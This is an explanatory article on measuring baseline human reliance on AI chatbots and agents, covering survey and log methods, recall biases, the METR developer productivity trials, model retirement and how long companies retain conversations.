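# Baseline Measurements of Human Reliance on AI

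## What reliance on AI means and what a baseline is for

A person relies on AI when their result or decision depends on the output of an AI system. A programmer who accepts suggested code relies on AI, and so does a patient who stays at home because a chatbot described a rash as harmless. A baseline measurement of reliance is a dated record of how a specified group behaves or what its members can do. The record is kept with the questions and tasks that produced it, so that someone can repeat the measurement years later and compare the results.

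Engineers and psychologists have studied reliance on autopilots and industrial controls for decades. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), programs that reply to ordinary language with generated text, brought the subject to the general public from about 2022. AI researchers have mostly studied other topics. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of roughly 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to users' cognition or mental health. A keyword search misses some work, and psychologists publish elsewhere, but the number is still very small.

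### The terms, through one case

Suppose a woman has had a headache for three days. She thinks it is tension and plans to wait. Then she describes it to a chatbot, reads that this kind of headache can need same-day attention, and calls her doctor. This is an ordinary way to use a chatbot. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 25% said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

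A woman who makes a phone call because an AI system advised it has relied on the system, since her decision depended on its answer. If she had been going to call anyway, the call would not count as reliance, or the answer would count only as reassurance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, that agreement between a person and an AI system does not show how the advice influenced the person. An observer also has to know what she thought before she asked. If she already had a judgment of her own and moved it towards the advice, the narrower term for what she did is deference.

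A person who asks an AI about a headache overrelies on it if she accepts wrong advice and underrelies on it if she rejects correct advice, which can be just as harmful. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, regardless of how the person feels about the system. Overreliance is therefore hard to measure with surveys. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter of US adults said in May 2026 that they had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Because they did not check, they cannot report how many of those answers were wrong.

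*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers still build on, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that a machine or person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trust influences reliance, but so do time, effort and the lack of an alternative. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

Survey figures suggest that people can rely on AI without strongly trusting it, so a survey of trust is a poor substitute for a measurement of reliance. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report on US adults who had recently used AI for health information in late 2025. Of these, 14% said the advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days, but only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. Even if all of that 4% skipped a visit, about ten in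 every fourteen people who skipped one did so without strong trust in the advice. They may still have trusted it somewhat, as a third of all these users did, so the figures do not show people acting on advice they disbelieve. Student interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) come closer to showing this, as students called AI terrible at mathematics but used it anyway because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

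Delegation means the woman lets an AI system act for her rather than only asking it for advice. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, might book the appointment or decide whether she needs one. A person may or may not check its actions and decisions.

Suppose she keeps asking for ten years. How well she can then judge without AI is her unaided performance, and a decline in it is skill atrophy, which many authors call deskilling. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* gives an early example from a Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas (growths that can become cancer) fell from 28% to 22% after they had worked with AI. Her teenage son has always asked a chatbot about his aches, so he never built the skill and has none to lose. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls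 this never-skilling. Measuring atrophy therefore requires adults who have the skill today, while measuring never-skilling requires children who have not yet reached the age at which people learn it.

### What a baseline adds to a trend line

Pollsters already track AI use over time. NORC, a US survey organisation, reports in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) that the share of adults who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 42% in August and 38% in November. Such trends are useful, but they don't show whether the people who took up AI are now better, worse or no different at judging how serious a headache is.

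Measuring a change requires knowing the starting level. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing one. Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios describing symptoms. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

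The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was significantly worse than the control group. The groups did not differ reliably in choosing a course of action, and participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time. Today's models would probably do better alone than those of 2024, but whether people would do better with them is an open question. Anyone who gives the same scenarios to a similar sample in 2034 can compare the new results with these.

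But an average doesn't show who changed. If 43% becomes 38%, everyone may have declined a little, or a minority who ask a chatbot about everything may have declined a lot. A panel study, which measures the same people repeatedly, can separate these possibilities because it records each person's starting point. Starting points also matter because people who take up AI differ from other people before they begin. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of US college graduates use chatbots for health, against 23% of people with a high school education or less. If frequent users judge symptoms better than others in 2034, their schooling may be the whole explanation.

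The remaining problem is that a great deal besides AI will change by 2034. Here a comparison group helps, made up of people with less or no exposure. Take some invented numbers. Frequent AI users judge 46% of symptoms correctly in 2026 and 39% in 2034, a fall of 7 points. People who hardly use AI go from 41% to 39%, a fall of 2. If whatever cost the second group 2 points cost everybody 2 points, the estimate of AI's effect is the other 5:

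(39 − 46) − (39 − 41) = −5

Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that frequent users would also have lost just 2 points if they had never used AI. Nobody can check that directly, although several earlier measurements of both groups can make it more or less believable. A researcher who has only the 2034 figures sees both groups at 39% and may well conclude that AI made no difference.

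### Which indicators can wait

Some measurements do not need taking now, because a researcher in 2036 will still be able to recover the 2026 value. Three questions help to pick out the ones that do:

1. Did someone record the indicator at the time, independently of what people remember later?
2. Can anyone still run the AI system that people were using?
3. Will people with little exposure to AI still exist?

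A question may be irrelevant to a particular indicator. Where it is relevant and the answer is no, reconstruction will probably fail.

The share of US adults who use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, 15% in June 2026, will remain usable as a baseline for what people said about themselves. Kikuchi and colleagues recorded it and published the questions, the detailed answers and the method. Nobody will need to run the chatbots again, because the indicator counts users and doesn't measure the quality of what they read. Researchers in 2036 also won't need to find unexposed people to know how many there were, because the published results break down health use of chatbots by education and by age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over.

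How far a chatbot's answer changes people's decisions about a symptom, especially when the answer is wrong, is hard to measure afterwards. The log of the woman's chat may preserve her question and the reply, but it might not include her earlier intention to wait or the phone call. The system may also become unavailable. One of the chatbots in the symptom study ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI (2026) said it would withdraw from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, four days after the study appeared. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, so it remained partly available for the time being.

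It would already be hard to assemble another control group with as little exposure to AI as the one from 2024. Its members could use whatever they normally used, which was mostly web search. Raynes and Maese report that 55% of recent users of AI health information got it from AI tools inside web search, such as the summaries Google shows with its results. Given the same instruction today, many people in a control group would read AI output.

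### Whether 2026 is already too late

That last difficulty could prompt the objection that it is too late for a baseline. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll, reports that in May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The objection is partly right, because a 2026 baseline cannot be a pre-AI baseline, however well it is designed. If some people's unaided judgment has already declined, their 2026 scores include that decline, and any change measured from those scores will be too small.

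The two percentages are also less comparable than they look. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), the topline from the same university centre, shows that the 52% came from a January 2025 question about whether people "ever" used such models. About 27% used them several times a week or more, and another 25% used them less often. Weekly use was therefore somewhere between 27% and 52%, and has since risen by at least 13 points and possibly by as much as 38.

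SSRS (2026), a polling firm with its own tracker, also reports that weekly chatbot use rose from 52% to 65%, but between February and May 2026. The matching figures are a coincidence, though if weekly use was about 52% in early 2026, it was probably much lower a year earlier. This confusion arose over sixteen months, in one of the simplest indicators, because a question changed.

The objection is not decisive, because agents that act alone are at an earlier stage of adoption than chatbots. In the May 2026 poll, Rainie and Anderson found that 20% of LLM users had built an AI agent. This is only a rough sign, since building an agent is a stricter criterion than using one, but it suggests that handing over whole tasks is much less common than asking questions.

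Use at work is uneven too. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed US adults use chatbots for tasks at work, an average that could include occupations where hardly anyone does. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates of more than a billion generative AI users worldwide, so most people in the world, and probably most people in many countries, have not started using it. Young children have barely begun to learn the skills in question. Their baseline will be what today's fifteen-year-olds can do unaided, though it will be imperfect because chatbots have been around for part of those teenagers' schooling.

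The Washington AI Network poll found that even in the United States, a third of adults had never used a chatbot as of May 2026. This group is shrinking, and if its members resemble people who do not use chatbots for health, they are older and less educated than average. Those differences would make them a poor comparison group for frequent users at any single moment, which is a reason to measure each of them before they start using chatbots.

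### Whether reliance on a good tool is any harm

Other critics accept that people will change but see nothing wrong with it. Calculators made people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic, and few regret the loss. Ibrahim and colleagues agree about calculators, because the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They think language models differ because the models are not reliably right across the range of things people ask, and because the abilities at stake, including critical reasoning, are the ones a person needs to notice a bad answer.

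Part of that argument is becoming outdated, because models have improved a great deal since 2025, and on many tasks a person who defers to them will now do better than one who does not. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that a more capable system's mistakes are harder to detect because all its output looks convincing. That seems plausible, but it does not establish how much harm the remaining mistakes do. They also concede that the documented harms are mostly isolated cases, and attribute this partly to the lack of valid ways to measure overreliance. This is a good reason to measure overreliance, but it is not evidence of what the measurements would find.

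Measuring a baseline doesn't require deciding whether reliance is good or bad. Reliance is not bad by definition, and the woman with the headache may have been right to call. Suppose that in 2034 people with chatbots choose the right course of action in 80% of cases, compared with 43% in 2024 for people with or without them. We need the 2024 figure to measure that gain. If unaided judgment fell over the same years, people could weigh the loss against the gain. However, the choice of what to record can still bias the result. A study that tests only unaided skill can find losses from reliance but not benefits. Testing the same people both with and without AI avoids this.

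## Why people misreport how they used to work and decide

A researcher in 2031 who has no earlier baseline could ask people how much they relied on AI in 2026. Most people will answer, many of them confidently, but memory researchers have worked out in some detail how people produce such answers, and their findings give little reason to trust the answers.

### How people arrive at an answer

If an interviewer asked the woman with the headache the question, she would ideally recall and count each occasion in 2026 when a chatbot changed what she did. Schwarz (2007), in *Retrospective and Concurrent Self-Reports*, explains that people can do this only for rare and important events, such as a divorce. Memories of frequent, ordinary acts blend into a general picture of what usually happens, so people can no longer recall the separate occasions. People can forget important events too. In a 1965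 study Schwarz cites, 42% of patients failed to mention an overnight hospital stay when interviewers asked about it a year later.

She can't count, so she estimates, starting from how much she uses AI now and looking for a reason to think 2026 was different. The psychologist Michael Ross argued in 1989 that people decide whether the past was different by using a theory about themselves, which may be that they have stayed the same or that they have changed.

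People who assume they haven't changed remember the past as more like the present than it was. Schwarz reviewed the evidence and found that people's recollections of their income, smoking and drinking depended heavily on what they earned, smoked or drank at the time of the interview. In one study, chronic pain patients kept daily diaries and later recalled the week. Those who were in a lot of pain when they answered remembered a worse week than their diaries showed, and those in little pain remembered a better one.

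People who assume they have changed tend to see a change even when there was none. In 1986 Ross and Conway gave students a study-skills course that did not improve their skills on any objective measure. Afterwards the students recalled their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, even though they had an incentive to recall those ratings accurately.

People will find it easy to apply both theories to AI. A programmer who has heard for years that AI transformed the profession may remember writing nearly everything by hand in 2026. The woman with the headache may believe she has always been sensible about symptoms. If her unaided judgment has declined without her noticing, she will assume it was never better than it is today and report no decline. The programmer would overstate the change and the woman would understate it, so a researcher cannot apply a standard correction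 without knowing which theory each person holds.

She then has to fit her estimate to the answer options, and people assume the middle of a scale is normal. Schwarz describes an experiment with 60 patients of a German mental health clinic, who reported how often they had various symptoms. Of those who saw a scale with high frequencies, 62% reported averages of more than twice a month, compared with 39% of those who saw low frequencies. The gap was widest for the vaguest symptom, sensitivity to changes in the weather, at 75% compared with 21%. "Relying on AI" is also rather vague, so the choice of scale may affect those answers too.

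### When "a lot" changes its meaning

Someone with a perfect memory could still give a misleading answer, because their standards may have changed. In 2026 the woman might ask a chatbot something three times a week and call that a lot. By 2031, with an agent handling her appointments and most of her messages, three questions a week may seem like almost nothing. Health researchers call this response shift, which Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) define in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* as a change in a person's internal standards, in their values, or in what they take the concept to mean. What people mean by "using AI" could easily change too, since they may start or stop counting the AI summary above their search results as AI.

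Response shift also affects studies that do have a baseline. If the woman rates her reliance at 7 out of 10 in both years, her ratings show no change even though her use has multiplied.

Researchers devised the then-test to correct for this. As *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* describes it, participants complete the follow-up questionnaire and then immediately answer the same questions again about the earlier date. They therefore judge both dates by one standard. Say the woman now gives her 2026 self a 3:

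- Ordinary change: 7 − 7 = 0
- Change by her 2031 standard: 7 − 3 = 4
- Response shift: 3 − 7 = −4

She might give the retrospective rating of 3 because her standard has moved or, equally, because she believes everybody used AI less in 2026, and the calculation can't distinguish between these reasons. The then-test works only if people remember their earlier state accurately, which the memory research calls into question. It also can't replace a baseline, because calculating the response shift requires the 7 she gave in 2026.

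Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues checked the assumptions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered questions about their health, before radiotherapy and again at the end of it, typically about six weeks later. Of 162 then-test answers, 102 differed from the original answer in the period the patient had in mind, the description of their health, or both. One man was supposed to judge the week before his first interview but talked about the time before his cancer diagnosis. The researchers concluded that the then-test may simply be "replacing one set of biases with another".

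That was a small study, and others are more favorable to the method. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, medical students' then-test ratings of their own performance were only slightly lower than their actual earlier ratings, and estimates of how much they had learned differed by 3.3% on average. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* keeps the then-test for older hospital patients but adds a separate adjustment for faulty recall. So the method may work reasonably well for specific skills over a short time, but reliance on AI over five years is a much harder case.

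### How reports of use compare with logs

People's reports of their digital media use correlate only moderately with logs of that use, although using a device might be easier to report than the pain, income and study skills covered by memory studies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of phones, social media and other digital media that had both asked people about their use and logged it. The main analysis combined 66 comparisons from 44 studies and found a correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use, where 1 would mean that the answers tracked the logs perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated.

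A correlation of 0.38 means that self-reports account for about 14% of the variance in logged use (0.38² ≈ 0.14). Misremembering doesn't explain all of the other 86%, because logs have errors too, such as counting an app that runs in the background. But a survey that sorts people into heavy and light users by their own account will put many of them in the wrong group.

Averaging mostly did not cancel out individual errors. Across 49 comparisons of averages, the reported figure was within 5% of the logged one in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23, so again there is no standard correction to apply. Parry and colleagues also note several studies in which the size of the error depended on how much the person used the device. That would be a particular problem when comparing frequent AI users with people who hardly use it, because the two groups would misreport by different amounts.

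The few newer studies that compare self-reported AI use with logs are somewhat more encouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers randomly allowed some students to use AI for a learning task. Permission raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points as measured from the students' ChatGPT accounts, and by 60.9 points as measured from their own reports. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an elite US college, found that the tasks students reported broadly matched those in logs of Claude and ChatGPT conversations, though the logs came from other people. People seem to answer accurately enough when asked whether they used AI for a specific recent task.

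People seem to report how they use ChatGPT less accurately than how much they use it. Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 24 people's survey answers with 24 donated chat histories. The two sources roughly agreed on the amount of use. However, a short paragraph was the typical prompt for a share of people about 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the logs, which contained far more one-line prompts. The median number of kinds of task was also four in the logs but two in the survey. The groups were tiny and Voncken did not match answers to individual logs, so some of the gap may reflect differences between people. Still, people would be expected to forget short, casual exchanges, and these may be where they accept answers with the least thought.

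### When people would rather not say

Some people remember their AI use but don't report it. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 university students about their own use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*. The researchers showed the results to other students, who mostly attributed them to shame and worries about seeming incompetent.

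The true figure may be below 90%, because students may overestimate how much others use AI. But if shame explains even part of the gap, survey trends could mislead, because shame can fade. If 90% of students used AI both now and in 2031 but became more willing to admit it, surveys could show use rising from 60% to 90%. Pressure can also lead people to overstate their use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed with the interviewer that employees might exaggerate their use if their employers want them to use AI.

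### What programmers believed about their own speed

A baseline should measure how AI affects people's work as well as how much they use it, and people can misjudge that effect even when the work is fresh in their minds. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each task.

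The programmers forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their task time by 19%.

The trial's measurement of what AI does for programmers is out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which today's models far surpass, and they were working on large projects that they already knew extremely well. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) recounts that METR later tried to repeat the trial and called the results "very weak evidence". The trial's evidence about self-report is much less dated, because better models don't obviously make people better at judging how they would have done without AI. But the trial had only sixteen participants, and the size of the error could be quite different now that the tools are stronger.

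The programmers were reasonably good at reporting how long each task took. The measured times were themselves self-reports, and when Becker and colleagues checked a subset against screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the programmers' reports and 25% by the recordings. The programmers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. They went wrong on the comparison, which required them to know how long a task would have taken under the other condition, when they had done each task only once.

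Their final estimate of 20% was close to their forecast of 24%, which suggests that they based it on a theory about AI, much as Ross's students based their answers on a theory about courses. Experts in economics and machine learning, who did none of the tasks, also expected AI to save time, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

### What technical workers say now

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, how AI affected their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about how much AI increased the value of what they produced, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because people use AI for extra jobs that are quick to do but not worth much. For example, someone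 might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, even though nobody particularly needed it.

METR gives several reasons to doubt its survey results. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and many other participants came through its staff's networks. METR's employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

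The survey also offers a small test of memory. Participants recalled that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. The programmers in the trial, who did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, believed that AI had cut their time by a fifth, which amounts to working 1.25 times as fast. The recollection is therefore close to what some programmers believed in 2025 and far from the effect the trial measured. This is only suggestive, because the two groups were different and answered different questions. But it is consistent with the possibility that people looking back recall, at best, what they used to believe about AI's effect rather than the effect itself.

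The survey will become more useful with time. Participants forecast a multiplier of 2.5 for March 2027, and METR wants to survey them again. It could then compare their forecasts with what they report later, without relying on anyone's memory of the forecast.

### What self-report is still good for

Surveys are still useful for some measurements. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, concludes that self-report remains suitable for subjective qualities such as confidence, but that a high score doesn't establish proficiency. Logs don't record how much a person trusts a chatbot, why they use one or what they intend to do next. The person is the best source for this information, provided that someone asks them at the time.

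Mistaken beliefs are worth recording in a baseline alongside measurements, because people act on them. Schwarz gives the example of colonoscopy patients, whose willingness to return depends on how much pain they remember, even when that differs from what they reported during the procedure. The same may be true of the METR trial, where 69% of the programmers kept using the AI code editor after the study ended. Their belief that it saved time may explain this better than the measured slowdown does, although some also said that working with AI took less effort.

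Asking people promptly means they don't have to reconstruct their habits or plans from memory, though shame and the wording of the scale affect answers about today as much as answers about the past. For example, before a woman with a headache opens a chatbot, she can say in a few seconds that she plans to wait rather than call her doctor. If she then calls, a month later she may sincerely remember that she was going to call anyway.

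## Records, AI systems and comparison groups that disappear

With a perfect memory, the woman with the headache could tell a researcher in 2031 what she had planned to do and what she did instead. The researcher would still need to know how good that chatbot's answers were to judge whether she was right to follow the advice. The researcher would also need to find people who had gone without such advice to judge what years of it had done to her.

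### Why last year's answers are hard to recover

Metaxa and Engler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that researchers who did not record a language model's answers at the time cannot find out later what it would have answered. They write about political information, but their four reasons (abbreviated DEEP) apply equally to medical advice.

- **Dynamic.** A model chooses its words partly at random, so two people can ask the same question on the same afternoon and get different answers. Many chatbots also search the web, where pages change. Companies may adjust a model without announcing it, and they don't consistently disclose changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model.
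- **Ephemeral.** The AI summary above Google's search results disappears when the reader closes the page, and so does a ChatGPT conversation held without logging in. If nobody asked a question at the time, there is no answer to find.
- **Embedded.** The model is one part of a larger product, with filters that can block or alter what goes in and what comes out. Two services built on the same model may therefore answer differently.
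- **Personalised.** ChatGPT gained a memory of its users in 2024, and most rivals followed. If the woman had once mentioned that she gets migraines, the chatbot might have treated her headache differently from a stranger's.

Metaxa and Engler want researchers to ask the models the same questions at regular intervals and store the answers. Metaxa helped build a system that does this, AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Every two weeks it prompts several models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics and records which pages they refuse to repeat. The researchers use the same version of each page every time, so a change in refusals can't come from a change in the text.

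Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing 20% of them, although OpenAI had announced no change to its abortion policy. According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5's rate was back to its earlier level a week later, so a researcher who started measuring in October would have missed the episode.

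These percentages are based on few pages, and just two account for the whole rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals. Dai and colleagues therefore checked whether chance could explain a similar rise in GPT-4.1. When they submitted the page "Abortion" another 100 times, the model refused openly 88 times and avoided the request in some other way the remaining 12. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. But it refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, although the regular monitoring had never recorded a refusal of that page. One query per round is evidently too few. Metaxa and Engler now recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, which multiplies the cost by the same factor.

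AI Watchman tracks refusals, so it wouldn't show whether a chatbot's advice about headaches had improved. It also can't query ChatGPT itself, so it approximates ChatGPT by calling both a GPT model and OpenAI's separate content filter through the company's programming interface (API). Feldmann and Gosain (2026) tested sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini and found that the web versions moderated more strictly than the APIs. An archive of API answers is therefore only a rough guide to what the public read, though it is far better than no archive.

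### Retired models and saved weights

An archive matters more because companies often retire old models within a year or two. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 for developers on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. AI Watchman tracked GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o powered one of the chatbots in the 2024 symptom study. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless there are safety or compliance concerns, but it gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity.

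Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, after which requests to that model fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet as retired. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial mostly used these models, so nobody can now repeat the trial with the same tools through Anthropic's own service. Models that are still available may also run differently than they used to. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the output is, from the newest version of its API.

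In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, even after retirement, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and it can't run without them. The commitment doesn't include access for researchers. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which paying subscribers can still use and developers can request, but it made no such promise for other models in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company attributes this to cost, which rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it runs.

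To reproduce the answer the woman read, a researcher who did get access to the weights would also need the system prompt in use that day, the web pages the search returned, whatever the chatbot had stored about her, and the filters that checked the exchange. Keeping the weights preserves none of these, even for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Even with everything in place, the model would still produce a range of answers because its output is partly random. That range might be close to what people saw in 2026 for a simple factual question that needs no search or personal history, but probably not for a question at the end of months of conversation. An experiment can avoid the problem by using a fixed advisor, an archived set of AI answers that every wave of participants sees unchanged, but this doesn't recover what people actually read.

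### How long companies keep conversations

Logs would show what the chatbots did answer, if they survive. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* give the following rules for personal accounts:

| Service | Saved conversations | Copies that may last longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Kept until the user deletes them | De-identified chats, and chats needed for security or legal reasons |
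| Claude | No fixed limit, and the user can delete them | De-identified copies for up to 5 years if the user allows training; flagged chats for up to 2 years |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Chats seen by human reviewers, for up to 3 years |

When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase it from their systems within 30 days. OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days and Google for 72 hours.

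Google's default setting will delete a Gemini conversation from December 2026 by June 2028. A researcher who asks people for their histories in 2031 may find five years of ChatGPT conversations and very little from Gemini users who never changed the setting. Any comparison between the two groups would partly reflect the companies' retention rules. People may also delete embarrassing conversations, which could well involve the same uses they leave out of surveys.

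Many people use AI inside another company's product, such as a symptom checker on a clinic's website. These products often use the model through an API, and the model's developer keeps the exchanges only briefly. OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit, with exceptions. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since June 2026 the company has kept even these customers' exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days, but only for safety work. Any longer record depends on whether the business that runs the product keeps one.

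For part of 2025, a court order in a lawsuit brought by the New York Times overrode OpenAI's rules and required the company to keep consumer conversations indefinitely, including ones that users had deleted. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The company still stores some data from April to September 2025, which a small legal and security team can use only to meet legal obligations. A US court has also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified logs in a copyright case, according to Tom’s Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*. Records that include deleted conversations would be unusually valuable for studying reliance in 2025, but they are kept for litigation.

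### What outside researchers can obtain

*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report from the US digital rights organisation CDT, identifies three ways for outsiders to get usage data: users donate their conversations, companies publish reports on how people use their products, or companies share data directly. But *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that technology companies have reduced researchers' special access to data and tools, started charging for it, or ended it.

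Some researchers have responded by running their own chatbots. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, gave people free use of two chatbots in return for permission to publish the conversations (*AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026). The resulting dataset, WildChat, is large but already old. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 1,039,785 conversations between April 2023 and May 1, 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Heavy users are overrepresented, and the plain interface lacked the features of commercial products. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered conversations from commercial products that people had made public through share links. Presumably people shared the conversations they wanted others to see, and someone who asked about a rash and then stayed at home had little reason to share that exchange.

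Donated histories are more useful for studying the past, because they include conversations from before the study began. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users exercised that right and donated 138,000 conversations, the earliest from December 2022. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) draws on the histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, which went back to when they opened their accounts. Researchers can therefore still collect some evidence about 2023. But people willing to hand over their private conversations may be unusual, and anything they deleted beforehand is missing.

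Researchers may gain a new way to obtain data in the European Union. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first such decision for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Vetted researchers will then be able to request data for studies of systemic risks, including those to public health and mental well-being.

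It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision concerns the search function, whose 159.1 million EU users are only part of the total. They see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If regulators agree, researchers might be able to study a far more typical set of users than donations provide, though they still could not request conversations that OpenAI had already erased.

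### Programmers who won't work without AI

Even with complete records, researchers would need a comparison group, and people are becoming less willing to join one. METR (2026) found this when it repeated the trial in which AI had slowed experienced programmers down. The second trial began in August 2025, and METR's February 2026 report covers 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 software projects. As before, the developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones allowed AI.

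| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that AI saved time. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved any. METR still believes it probably did, and that the true savings were larger than its estimates, because of who and what was missing from the data.

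More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if participants hold back the tasks it speeds up most. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, five would take 9 hours each and the other five would take 4 hours each, saving 35 of the 100 hours, or 35%. If the programmer submits only the first five tasks, the trial will find a saving of 10%.

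This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI would speed up most, which the mistaken beliefs of the first trial's participants give reason to doubt. But some of the expected differences are very large. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would otherwise take 20. It is hard to imagine an error large enough to reverse that gap, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, though its size is much less certain. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias, but that minority probably includes the most active AI users.

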